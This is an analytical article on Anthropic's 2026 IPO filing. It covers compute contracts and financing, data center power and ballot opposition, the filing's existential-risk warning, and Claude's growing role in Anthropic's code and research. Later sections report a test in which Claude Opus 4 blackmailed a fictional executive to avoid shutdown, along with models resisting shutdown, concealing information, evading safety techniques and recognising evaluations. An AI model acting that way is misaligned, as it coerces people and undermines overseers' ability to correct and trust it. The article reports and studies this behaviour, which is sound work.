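On these figures, serving customers looks very profitable. Anthropic would keep about two thirds of its revenue even after subtracting all $3.17 billion of sales, marketing and partnership costs. Some costs, such as the cost of serving people who use Claude for free, may be recorded elsewhere in the accounts, so the true margin could be lower.

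Margins like these would make cutting back on training an attractive response to financial trouble, but the long contracts limit how much it would save. Anthropic would still have to pay for the chips, and using them to serve customers instead would help only if there were demand for the extra capacity.

### Whether Anthropic can pay

The $125.2 billion lease costs about $25 billion a year before interest if spread evenly over five years. That is more than Anthropic's revenue of about $19.7 billion in the twelve months to June 2026, but 37% of revenue at the third-quarter pace of $67.8 billion a year. Anthropic held $131.7 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of June, which would cover the lease with $6.5 billion left over if it had no other bills.

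How heavy the lease becomes depends on growth. If revenue is $67.8 billion in the first year of the lease, the fifth year looks like this:

| Yearly change in revenue | Revenue in year five | Lease as a share of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −20% | $28 billion | 90% |
| 0% | $68 billion | 37% |
| +25% | $166 billion | 15% |
| +50% | $343 billion | 7% |

Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments before the end of 2030. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the first twelve months, which leaves $380.9 billion for the next three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. Nearly all the remaining commitments fall between 2031 and 2045, at an average of about $30 billion a year.

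In the third quarter Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and came close to breaking even. To spend $117 billion a year on compute at the same ratio, it would need annual revenue of about $200 billion, three times the third-quarter pace. It would reach that in about three years if revenue grew roughly 45% a year, which is far slower than its growth in 2026 but very fast for a company of this size.

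If revenue stayed at $67.8 billion instead, and other costs stayed at their third-quarter level, excluding the donation charge, Anthropic would run short by about $72 billion a year and use up its cash in less than two years. It could cancel the SpaceXAI contracts, which might save up to $37 billion a year until they expire in 2029.

Anthropic's position is much safer over the next year. Sean counts $146.7 billion available at the end of September, made up of $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and $14.8 billion in unused credit. That is about twice what falls due in the following twelve months. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise another $56 billion to $63 billion before fees.

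### Suppliers who are also investors, customers and rivals

Several of the companies that sell Anthropic computing power also finance it:

- Google bought about $10 billion of preferred shares under an agreement signed in March 2026, and Anthropic can ask it for up to $20 billion more through December 2030.
- Amazon bought about $5 billion of the same shares under an April agreement and offered up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. It also holds $6.2 billion of older, interest-free loans.
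- Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of cash for chip rent.

The Broadcom notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a "Breach Period" under the contract. Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. The notes ease the pressure on cash while new data centers start earning money, but the debt grows in the meantime. A $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion at the lower rate and $1.90 billion at the higher one. Anthropic's draft prospectus acknowledged that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips* (Dina, 2026).

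On the day of the S-1, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a new company that will borrow money, buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom is also taking on risk by supporting the chips' resale value, up to the amount of the safest layer of debt. If Anthropic stopped paying and the used chips sold for little, Broadcom would bear part of the loss.

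Critics call arrangements like these circular financing, because a supplier's investment returns to it as sales. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, since the supplier reports revenue that it partly funded. The suppliers' money covers a fairly small share of Anthropic's contracts with Google, Amazon and Broadcom. The 2026 agreements with the three companies provide up to $92 billion, while the contracts come to about $392 billion, not counting the later chips. More than three quarters of the money must therefore come from customers or other investors.

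The conditions on the financing are a bigger concern. Google can defer its funding if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Anthropic says it has exceeded them so far, but if sales fell, Google could defer the money just when Anthropic needed it. Amazon's funding depends on capacity milestones, so slow data center construction could delay it.

Google, Amazon and Microsoft resell Claude, compete with it, and buy it for their own use or products. Forlini quotes Anthropic's warnings that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and learn things about its operations that help them compete. But a cloud company that owns Anthropic shares and earns money from selling Claude also has good reasons to keep it running, and a chip shortage would test which of these interests is stronger.

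Anthropic is trying to depend less on the cloud companies. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide the land, buildings and power and manage the data centers, while Anthropic leases the chips. Forlini describes the $125.2 billion lease as part of this plan. This arrangement reduces the cloud companies' influence but increases Broadcom's, and Anthropic takes on more of the risk that the equipment goes unused.

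### Strength or danger

Supporters of the contracts can point to the third quarter, when a lack of cheaper long-term capacity hurt Anthropic's margins. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to need even more capacity than it has ordered. The company has also built software that spreads its work across chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, which helps it use whatever capacity arrives and reduces any one supplier's leverage. Payments generally begin as suppliers deliver capacity, so a late data center delays some of the bill as well as the revenue.

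Kahn is more concerned that competition will force prices down. Parekh expects OpenAI to use Anthropic's margins, now that they are public, to set its own prices. If Anthropic had cut its prices by a fifth in the third quarter and usage had stayed the same, its compute cost would have risen from 58 to about 73 cents per dollar of revenue. Lower prices might increase usage, but that could require still more chips. Anthropic acknowledges in the S-1 that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

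The contracts look like an advantage through most of 2027, when Anthropic has ample cash and has recently run short of computing capacity. Their value from late 2027 to 2030 is much less certain. If Anthropic lost customers to a rival while the AI market kept growing, other companies would probably want its spare capacity, and it might recover some of the cost if its contracts let it pass the capacity on. If demand for AI weakened everywhere, few companies would want that capacity. Google's and Amazon's own AI businesses would also suffer, and Broadcom could be left supporting the value of chips that were in little demand.

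## Power, water and opposition to data centers

Anthropic has commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing, but it can't earn revenue from the chips until they are installed in data centers with enough electricity. The S-1 warns that this may take longer and cost more than Anthropic expects. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes called compute and energy the company's biggest hurdles, but did not count regulation among them.

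### The warnings

Electricity is the main concern. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s SEC Filing Cites Power Limits as FT Reports $3.4 Billion Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its 2 November amendment, described access to power as a limit on data center expansion in several markets, including the United States. New power plants, transmission lines and grid connections can take years to complete. Anthropic had made a similar complaint in an earlier policy report, noting that US electricity demand grew by less than 1% a year on average for two decades, so the power industry is not used to building quickly.

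Heatmap News' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Is Worried About Data Center Power* (2026) quotes a further warning that labor shortages, permitting delays, tariffs and interest rates could hold up building power plants and power lines. A finished data center could stand idle because a utility hasn't finished a substation.

Anthropic also warns that delays in securing water could hold up new capacity. Many data centers cool their chips by evaporating water, which is a problem where water is already scarce. Cooling systems that use less water often need more electricity, so easing a water shortage can worsen a power shortage.

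*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that data center development "has prompted public controversy and regulatory scrutiny" over the environment, land, water and scarce power. Anthropic says its business could suffer if regulators respond with new requirements or charges.

Heatmap News counted 14 uses of "energy" in Anthropic's risk factors, but only four of "climate" or "climate change". Latitude Media's *Cracks emerge in data centers' gas buildout* found only a brief mention of solar, wind, nuclear and other clean power, which Anthropic warns "may not be available in the quantities or on the timelines we require". Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, points out that the company is relying on gas while saying little about the consequences for the climate. Shareholders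 have a financial reason to care, because data centers are a growing target of climate lawsuits, according to a London School of Economics report cited in Intelligize's *Data Centers Generate AI—and Risk—for Issuers*. The report counted 249 new climate lawsuits worldwide in 2025.

### How much power Anthropic needs

Published accounts of the S-1 give no figures for Anthropic's total electricity use, emissions or water consumption. Anthropic has said publicly that training a single frontier model will soon take gigawatts of power, and that the US AI sector will need at least 50 gigawatts over the next several years. One gigawatt is enough for roughly 700,000 American homes.

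Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) estimates Anthropic's contracted capacity at 15 gigawatts as of October 2026 and traces between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts of that to particular sites. Powering those sites could emit 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year by 2028. The central estimate of 32 million is slightly more than all of California's power plants emitted in 2024. Gas would supply about 87% of the electricity and coal 11%.

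These estimates depend heavily on how the group assigns grid power to Anthropic. It assumes that extra demand makes gas and coal plants run harder, because existing wind and solar farms cannot produce more on request. It therefore credits Anthropic with no renewable power from the grid, which makes the company's estimated emissions per unit of electricity about 35% higher than the US average. At the average rate, the central estimate would fall to about 24 million tonnes. The group's assumption seems reasonable for the next few years, but it would fail if Anthropic paid for enough new wind or solar power. The group found such commitments in Norway and Canada, but none in the United States.

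### Anthropic's own sites and its suppliers' sites

Until now Anthropic has mostly used data centers that belong to other companies. It is moving towards dedicated sites, partly through a $50 billion investment in Texas and New York, and will bear more of the risks itself.

When Amazon, Google or Microsoft runs a data center, that company must get the permits, find the power and deal with the neighbors, so Anthropic's main risk is that the capacity arrives late or never. The law firm Crowell & Moring writes that local bans have made projects take longer as developers look for other sites, and that public opposition led Amazon's cloud division to cancel major construction in Virginia. A company as large as Amazon can often build somewhere else, but Anthropic has little control over how long that takes. A supplier that is short of power may also supply its own AI business first.

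Anthropic directly pays more of the cost at sites that partners develop for it. Some of these data centers will burn gas on site to generate electricity, and Anthropic will pay for the fuel, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). The sites also need pipelines with enough capacity for the extra gas.

Anthropic may already have bought some of the equipment. *Anthropic buys $3.4bn of gas generators, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company paid $3.4 billion to take over orders for 1.7 gigawatts of Caterpillar generators from OnePWR, a San Antonio firm. *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* (Hong, 2026) calls it the largest purchase of power equipment by an AI company. Neither Anthropic nor OnePWR had publicly confirmed the deal by 8 November, but OnePWR's financial adviser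 lists a $3.4 billion sale to an unnamed AI lab.

Higher gas prices would probably hurt Anthropic less than delays would. A gas generator burns very roughly 9 million British thermal units (Btu) of gas per megawatt-hour of electricity. If all 1.7 gigawatts ran continuously for a year, a price rise of $1 per million Btu would add about $130 million to the fuel bill, little more than 1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter alone.

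The cost of breakdowns is harder to estimate. An AI data center's power use can rise or fall by megawatts within milliseconds, which strains generators. Latitude Media lists several failures in 2026, including cracked gas turbines at the Memphis campus of xAI, part of the SpaceX group that rents chips to Anthropic. A Virginia data center run by another company, Vantage, lost power from its on-site gas plant and ran on diesel for nearly 24 hours, and residents complained about noise and air pollution. On-site gas plants let developers avoid waiting for a grid connection, but they can give neighbors more reason to oppose later projects.

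### From a refused permit to lost sales

Suppose a town refuses a permit for a 500-megawatt data center that Anthropic expected to use from January 2028. The developer spends a year finding other land and applying for a new grid connection. Anthropic probably owes little or no rent for the missing capacity, since its payments generally begin on delivery. But it is 500 megawatts short of its plan and has to decide what to give up.

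Anthropic could rent replacement capacity under expensive short-term contracts, as it did in the third quarter of 2026. If none was available, it could move chips from research to serving customers. Research appears to use most of its compute, so this could protect sales for a while, but it would hurt the company later if its next model was worse than a rival's. If Anthropic kept those chips on research, it would have to limit customers' use of Claude and would lose sales immediately.

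If a state regulator made large electricity users pay for a new transmission line, the data center's owner would try to pass the charge on to Anthropic, which would then have to raise its prices or accept a lower margin. A large enough charge could also lead the developer to abandon the site, leaving Anthropic with the same shortage as if the permit had been refused.

Gizmodo relayed a CNBC report from August 2026 that Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, was meeting potential investors and that the prospectus would describe public hostility to AI and data centers as a "key risk factor". According to 杨's Chinese summary of the same report, *报道：Anthropic招股书或把美国公众对AI的抵制情绪列为风险因素*, investors repeatedly asked Rao how a slowdown in data center construction would affect the company.

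### The pledge on household bills

In February 2026 Anthropic promised to cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices caused by its data centers (SiliconANGLE, 11 February 2026). E&E News' *Anthropic pledges to cover data center electricity costs* compares the pledge with a draft White House agreement that would ask large technology companies to pay for their own electrical infrastructure and avoid raising nearby residents' rates.

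Anthropic has committed to paying for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers, including the share that a utility would otherwise pass on to other customers. It has also committed to trying to bring enough new generation online to match its demand. Where that generation isn't ready, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand has raised electricity prices, and cover the difference. It is also investing in systems that cut its data centers' power use when grid demand peaks.

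The bill for grid upgrades is fairly easy to check because a utility knows what a substation cost, but the effect on electricity prices is much harder to establish. If households in a region use 10 billion kilowatt-hours a year and a data center raises the price by 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, they pay $20 million more a year. Meters don't record that increase, so someone has to estimate what the price would have been without the data center, while fuel costs, the weather and other companies' demand are also changing it. The value of the pledge therefore depends on who makes the estimate and whether Anthropic publishes it.

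The pledge directly covers only data centers that partners develop for Anthropic's own work. For capacity that it leases in existing data centers, Anthropic says only that it is "exploring further ways" to address the effect on prices. Leased capacity made up most of its supply when it wrote the pledge, so households near those sites had no firm promise from Anthropic. Coverage should grow as the company moves to dedicated sites.

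A data center that burns gas on site to generate its own power puts less pressure on electricity prices, but it competes for gas with the many households that use it for heating. Anthropic's promise covers only electricity prices, and Latitude Media expects demand from data centers to push gas prices up further at a time when American gas exports are already in high demand.

### The votes of 3 November

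Eight days after Anthropic published its S-1, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) identifies the exception as Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to require reviews of some developments, including data centers.

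Voters approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones. In the other 13 contests the industry lost, voters presumably rejected proposals that would have helped it. Ohio held 21 of the 41 votes, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). Four Ohio communities banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. A one-gigawatt campus needs forty times as much, so this limit rules out the sites AI companies most want but allows small ones.

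The score of 40 to 1 probably overstates the opposition, because a question is more likely to reach the ballot where people have already organized against a project. Polls of the wider public still show strong opposition. Trapnell cites an October survey in which 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centers. In a national Gallup poll published in May, 70% of Americans opposed an AI data center in their own area. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) lists energy bills, land use and local control among voters' concerns.

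The results support Anthropic's warning that opposition is a business risk, which was already well known by October. They are weaker evidence that the company will run short of capacity, because developers can look elsewhere when one town bans construction. But each ban increases competition for the remaining sites, and the places that still want data centers can ask for more in return. State rules could matter more than any single town's vote. In August, Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, signed an order setting strict standards for data center development across the state.

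Anthropic supports federal changes that would speed up permits, transmission lines and grid connections. These would shorten the wait for power but wouldn't necessarily make a town accept a data center. After the votes, the White House didn't seem eager to override local opposition. EconoTimes reported that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said data centers could still expand and that President Trump respected communities that opposed them.

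The industry replies that data centers bring jobs, tax revenue and investment. Anthropic expects its current projects to create thousands of construction jobs and hundreds of permanent ones. If those projects are the $50 billion program in Texas and New York, that is more than $50 million of investment for each permanent job, so a town that mainly wants long-term jobs could do better with almost any other large development. The property tax argument is stronger, because a data center full of expensive equipment can pay a lot of tax while adding few children to the schools or cars to the roads, as long as the town hasn't waived the tax to attract it.

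Anthropic also argues that AI can spur energy investment the country needs anyway. A large new customer can lower other people's bills by sharing the fixed cost of the grid, but only if it pays for its own connection and new power plants keep up with its demand. Anthropic has promised to pay for connecting its dedicated sites and to work towards adding enough new power to meet its demand. Its warnings about power shortages suggest that adding enough will be difficult.

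## The warning that AI could threaten humanity

On page 46 of the October S-1, twenty pages into the risk factors, Anthropic warns that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Researchers usually call a risk existential if it could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's future. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public.

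The warning appears in a 61-word sentence in a risk section of about 70,000 words, and most of that sentence qualifies it. Carpenter (2026) quotes the sentence in full in *AI's exciting investment opportunity*.

### What the warning depends on

Anthropic writes that the danger arises if developers do not build, release and run advanced systems "with appropriate safeguards, oversight, and security measures". It says the danger is greater if people misuse the systems or turn them into weapons, if copies of them spread, or if they operate with a high degree of autonomy. The word "particularly" introduces this list, so a system with poor safeguards could cause a catastrophe without any of these circumstances. Anthropic doesn't define "appropriate" or "sufficiently advanced" in this sentence.

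Other passages in the filing make it hard to read this sentence as a remote hypothetical. Anthropic writes that AI systems are already becoming more autonomous and acting "with less human oversight". It also admits, in a passage quoted by ABC News, that its safeguards against misuse and misbehavior "are incomplete" and that people or models have already gotten around some of them. So by Anthropic's own account, some of the warning's conditions already hold to a degree. That doesn't make today's models an existential danger, because the warning concerns more advanced systems and incomplete safeguards may be good enough for weaker ones. But safety has to improve as the models become more capable.

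Anthropic also describes how AI could cause harm without anyone intending it. A system might be misaligned, follow a badly specified objective or try to preserve itself, and then "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". The scale matters because a company can run thousands of copies of one model, and they could all make the same mistake before anyone had checked the first result.

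### Whose concern it is

Anthropic writes that "concerns have been raised" that AI could destroy humanity, some by its own people and others by officials, outside researchers and others in the industry. It does not say that it believes this itself. The wording is safe for a legal document because nobody can deny that the concerns exist. Mowshowitz noted that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice.

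Anthropic attributes concerns about AI to other people only when the possible harm is existential. On page 7, in a passage on safety and ethics, it states in its own voice that misaligned systems could "corrupt institutional decision-making or cause large-scale harm through autonomous actions".

Some of those people hold senior positions at Anthropic. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, publicly accused AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that he had just quit Anthropic, and raised the question of how the lawyers working on the IPO would word such a risk. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, agreed with Coxon. According to The State of AI, he wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the probability above 10% within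 the decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

Dario Amodei has given a range of 10% to 25%, which Nolan describes as Amodei's estimate of the probability that AI destroys humanity. Huxiu's *Anthropic伪人公司* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company, describes the upper figure as the chance that things go "very, very badly". This second description is broader because it could cover disasters that billions of people survive, such as a lasting worldwide dictatorship built on AI. A 25% chance of disaster could therefore include a much smaller chance of extinction. Hubinger's figure is easier to interpret because he referred to human deaths and gave a time limit.

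The S-1's sentence gives no probability, and "could" covers a danger of one in a million as well as one in four. There are good reasons to leave a probability out, since no accepted method exists for calculating one, Amodei's range is a personal judgment, and Anthropic's managers may disagree with each other. Still, an investor who had heard Amodei speak would probably expect the company to be far more worried than this sentence suggests.

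Amodei has also been more specific about timing than the warning on page 46, which gives no date. Ortutay recalls that he warned in September that AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents capable of taking over the entire internet within six to twelve months. That period ends in September 2027, less than a year after the listing.

The State of AI argued before the filing that discussing existential risk had unusually little downside for Anthropic, because it set the company apart from its rivals. The threat of lawsuits over an S-1 may explain why the filing's warning is so much more guarded than what Anthropic's own people say in public.

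### The harm to the business

Anthropic says these dangers could hurt its business by damaging its reputation, driving away customers and prompting regulation. This reasoning applies to an accident that leaves customers and regulators in place. If a model shut down a hospital network, for example, other hospitals might cancel their contracts and a government might restrict the product.

The concern about cancelled contracts doesn't apply to extinction, because no customers would be left to cancel. Extinction would also wipe out every other investment, so the risk of it gives a buyer no financial reason to prefer another company's shares. As a financial warning, the passage is therefore mostly about terrible but survivable accidents, although its most memorable words are about humanity.

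Anthropic warns that a serious incident involving any company's frontier AI, not just its own, could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to "sweeping regulatory responses that could adversely affect our business". Something similar happened in nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, when Germany shut down reactors whose owners had nothing to do with the accident.

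Anthropic's spending on safety does little to protect it from its rivals' mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that five developers, including Anthropic, each have a 2% chance of a serious accident in a given year, and that their accidents are independent. The chance that at least one has an accident is about 9.6%. If Anthropic cut its own risk to zero, the chance would still be about 7.8%. The Straits Times mentions a recent example, in which an OpenAI model breached Australia's health system database. Any rules that a government adopts after such an incident are likely to apply to Claude as well.

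Backlash could also help Anthropic if customers moved to the developer they considered safest. Anthropic has tried to earn that reputation, and strict rules might hurt less careful rivals more. But a ban or a long pause in releases would affect every developer, and Anthropic would still have to pay very large bills for computing capacity.

### Blackmail and resistance to shutdown

Anthropic's most concrete warning on page 46 is that models, "including our own", have already shown self-preserving behavior, including attempts to resist shutdown and to "conceal or manipulate information". Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that the company also disclosed behavior resembling blackmail.

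The best-known evidence for this comes from experiments with invented people and companies. In May 2025, Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had just released, had tried to blackmail people when it faced shutdown. Lawfare describes one version of the experiment:

1. Researchers put an AI assistant in charge of a fictional company's email and told it that one of its goals was to promote American industrial competitiveness.
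2. One email indicated that an executive called Kyle planned to switch the assistant off and replace it with a new version.
3. Another email contained evidence that Kyle was having an affair.

In one run, the model threatened to reveal the affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, Claude Opus 4 engaged in blackmail or similar misconduct in as many as 96% of the scenarios tested. It was most likely to do so when it faced replacement or when its assigned goals conflicted. Models from other developers behaved similarly.

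The model used blackmail to resist being shut down, so these two disclosures partly describe the same events. No real person received a threat, but the S-1 also describes cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's models got into the systems of real outside organizations.

The researchers were looking for a failure, so they gave the model a threat, a secret and access to email together. Ordinary work rarely combines these, so the 96% doesn't estimate how often Claude blackmails its users. The experiments do show that a model trained to be helpful could choose coercion without anyone asking for it. This matters more as businesses give Claude access to real mailboxes, which may well contain both someone's secrets and plans to replace software.

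The results were also about seventeen months old when Anthropic published the S-1, and the company had since released several newer models. A lower rate of blackmail in a later test would be encouraging but not conclusive. In the September draft, Anthropic warned that "potential model awareness of our evaluation efforts" seriously limits its ability to assess safety. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would at work, or worse if it treats an obviously fictional Kyle as a character in a story. Either way, researchers can learn less from the test about what the model would do in a real office.

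Anthropic's wording is cautious here too. It refers to outputs that people could interpret as "coercive, deceptive, or manipulative", which avoids the question of whether a model has intentions. The answer may not matter much to a customer, since an executive who receives a blackmail message has the same problem whether the model wants to survive or is imitating stories about machines that do.

### Capabilities that outrun safety measures

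Anthropic warns that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" the matching safety measures. Suppose a thorough safety evaluation takes three months and a developer has a new model ready every six, so the evaluators can finish before the next model arrives. If new models are ready every two months instead, the evaluators are still testing one when the next is ready, and the developer has to wait, hire more evaluators or release a model it understands less well.

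*Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes the company's admission that it may not identify a significant acceleration in its own development "until after it has occurred". One reason is that Anthropic's models now do a growing share of its research. Anthropic writes that the risks "will increase" as AI automates more of this work, whereas most warnings in a prospectus use "may" or "could".

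The draft also says that testing can miss unexpected abilities that models sometimes develop during training, and that Anthropic may not discover them until after release, when they have already led to a serious incident.

Commercial pressure makes it harder for Anthropic to delay new models. Customers use Claude more when Anthropic releases new models, and the draft described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. Mills sees a fundamental tension, because public investors will expect Anthropic to build better models than its competitors. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for "pacing the frontier", and Anthropic released a new version of its Opus model ten days later. The essay and the release are compatible if Amodei meant that all developers should slow down together, which is how Mowshowitz reads the S-1. Mowshowitz concludes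 that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company whether or not its competitors do, but will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

The draft called safety work "resource-intensive" and said its financial return was unclear, but did not disclose how much the company spent on it. Anthropic had said earlier in September that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That figure is a poor measure of effort because it covers only one week and leaves out researchers' time, and because some useful safety work needs little computing power. Figures for several years would be more informative because they would show whether safety kept its share as research grew.

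### The September draft and the length of the warnings

The confidential draft leaked, as *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reported, so readers can compare it with the public version. Both contain the phrase "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and refer to resisting shutdown and concealing information. Reuters described the draft as warning that models *could* behave in self-preserving ways, while Anthropic writes in the October text that they "have exhibited" such behavior. The wording may have changed, or the difference may come only from the reporter's paraphrase.

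The risk section grew from roughly 80 pages in the draft to about 94 in the public filing, but its share of the document barely changed, from 31% of the draft's main body to 28% of the public filing (using Ortutay's count of 93 pages out of 335). Anthropic evidently did not soften its most alarming phrase, even after that phrase had made headlines around the world.

LampLighter (2026), in *Anthropic IPO Warns Its AI Could Blackmail People*, reports that the technology site Ars Technica counted 93 pages and more than 70,000 words in Anthropic's risk factors section. SpaceX's section has 38 pages, about two fifths as many.

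The risk section is long only partly because the technology is frightening. Ars Technica found hundreds of potential problems in it, including ordinary ones such as losing key staff. The content of the warnings is more unusual than their length. Reuters found that few companies, if any, had ever told investors that their technology might cause human extinction.

### The "age of miracles"

The S-1 also contains a letter from Anthropic's seven founders, who write that they aim to "bring forth an age of miracles". On its IPO website, Anthropic introduces the letter by saying that AI, "if managed well", could bring benefits including faster scientific progress, much higher economic growth and cures for major diseases.

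The founders trace both this promise and the dangers to the power of AI, which they describe as a way to harness thought itself. They argue that "anything so powerful can be used for ill as well as good". For example, a model with enough knowledge of proteins to help design a medicine may also be able to help somebody make a toxin, and a developer can't easily remove the second ability without weakening the first.

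Both outcomes also depend on how people manage AI, with benefits "if managed well" and existential danger if safeguards are missing. The founders present Anthropic as a company that can manage AI well, and write that they started it largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers". Ortutay observes that the company presents the IPO as a step towards reducing the risks. The reasoning is roughly that somebody will build this technology, that it is better if a careful developer is among the leaders, and that leading takes more money than private investors can easily supply.

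This argument has two weaknesses. Anthropic can manage only its own models, and it admits that a rival's accident could still bring disaster on the industry. It also has to keep building more powerful systems to stay among the leaders, and the draft acknowledged that developing highly advanced models "could further increase the risk that our models cause harm". The argument succeeds only if Anthropic's presence at the frontier makes other developers or governments more careful, and if this reduces the danger by more than its own models add to it. The founders can point to safety research that rivals also use, but nobody can reliably measure either effect.

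Anthropic also words the promise and the warning differently. It writes "we believe" when it predicts that AI will transform every sector of the economy, but "concerns have been raised" when it discusses human extinction. Much of the case for buying the shares rests on the predicted transformation. Models powerful enough to bring it about would presumably also count as "sufficiently advanced", so the warning on page 46 would apply to them.

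## Models that write Anthropic's code and do its safety research

Anthropic uses its models internally before it sells them and keeps some for internal use only, which the S-1 covers in a separate warning. The models "write a large and growing share of our code", according to a passage that Nolan quotes, and increasingly do Anthropic's research, including safety research. If they behaved in misaligned ways, they could "undermine that work", put weaknesses into Anthropic's systems "or into the training of future models", or operate outside its intended controls.

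### How a fault could pass from one model to the next

Claude helps write the software that Anthropic uses to build later Claude models. Suppose Claude writes a program that scores a new model's honesty, and the program mistakenly counts evasive answers as honest. The new model passes by giving evasive answers, then helps write the next version of the program. If that version keeps the faulty rule, a third model will pass in the same way.

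This could happen without any model trying to deceive anyone, though a misaligned model might also plant such a fault deliberately. Either kind of fault could go unnoticed for a long time, because people have less reason to investigate a reassuring result from a safety test than a bug in a payment system that customers are complaining about.

Anthropic can try to catch these faults by measuring how well aligned each new model is. But Nolan reports that, according to Anthropic, its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives or behavior, and the company warns that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result".

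In a hypothetical case, a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is seriously misaligned, and its tests catch nine out of ten such models without false alarms. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. If the tests caught only half of the misaligned models, the chance after a pass would be about 5%. The developer would see the same result in both cases, so it might not realize that its tests had become less reliable.

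### How much of the work Claude does

The warning gives no percentages, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026. Before Claude Code's preview release in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

The typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because more lines don't always mean more useful software. Someone still has to check all the code, though, and an engineer who spends as much time reading code as in 2024 has only an eighth as much time for each line.

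Anthropic acknowledges that human review could become the bottleneck, and it now has Claude check proposed code changes as well. It estimates that these checks would have caught about a third of the bugs that its engineers missed and that caused past failures of claude.ai. But Claude often reviews code that Claude wrote, and both copies may miss the same errors.

Claude's share of research is smaller. In September, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reported the company's first figure for the share Claude leads, 26%. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese account of the same announcement, adds that Claude had led less than 1% in February. By August, Claude was at least collaborating on more than 90% of the work, but it did none of the measured work entirely by itself.

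To produce these figures, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude judged how far AI had automated it. Anthropic therefore used Claude to estimate its own reliance on Claude. This doesn't make the estimate wrong, but it shows how quickly that reliance spreads to work that outsiders would use to check on the company.

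People still make most of the decisions about which problems to study and which results to trust. Anthropic tested part of this judgment on 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn. It gave models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the human 51% of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the test doesn't show that Claude has better judgment than the researchers. The rise over five months is more informative, although another copy of Claude graded the suggestions.

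### Why Anthropic relies on it

Mowshowitz thinks the S-1 puts "closing the loop" at the core of Anthropic's business plan. By this he means recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system develops a better successor. He says Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

Improving models faster gives a developer a commercial advantage. If two developers start level and one begins to improve its models twice as fast, in eighteen months it will make as much progress as the other makes in three years. Customers who pay by the token can switch to the better model almost at once. Anthropic also spends most of its computing budget on training and research, so it gains a great deal from getting more out of each experiment.

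This makes the warning hard to act on. Anthropic could avoid the danger by giving the work back to people, but it would lose most of its engineering output. If it gave back only the safety research, that research might fall even further behind the company's models.

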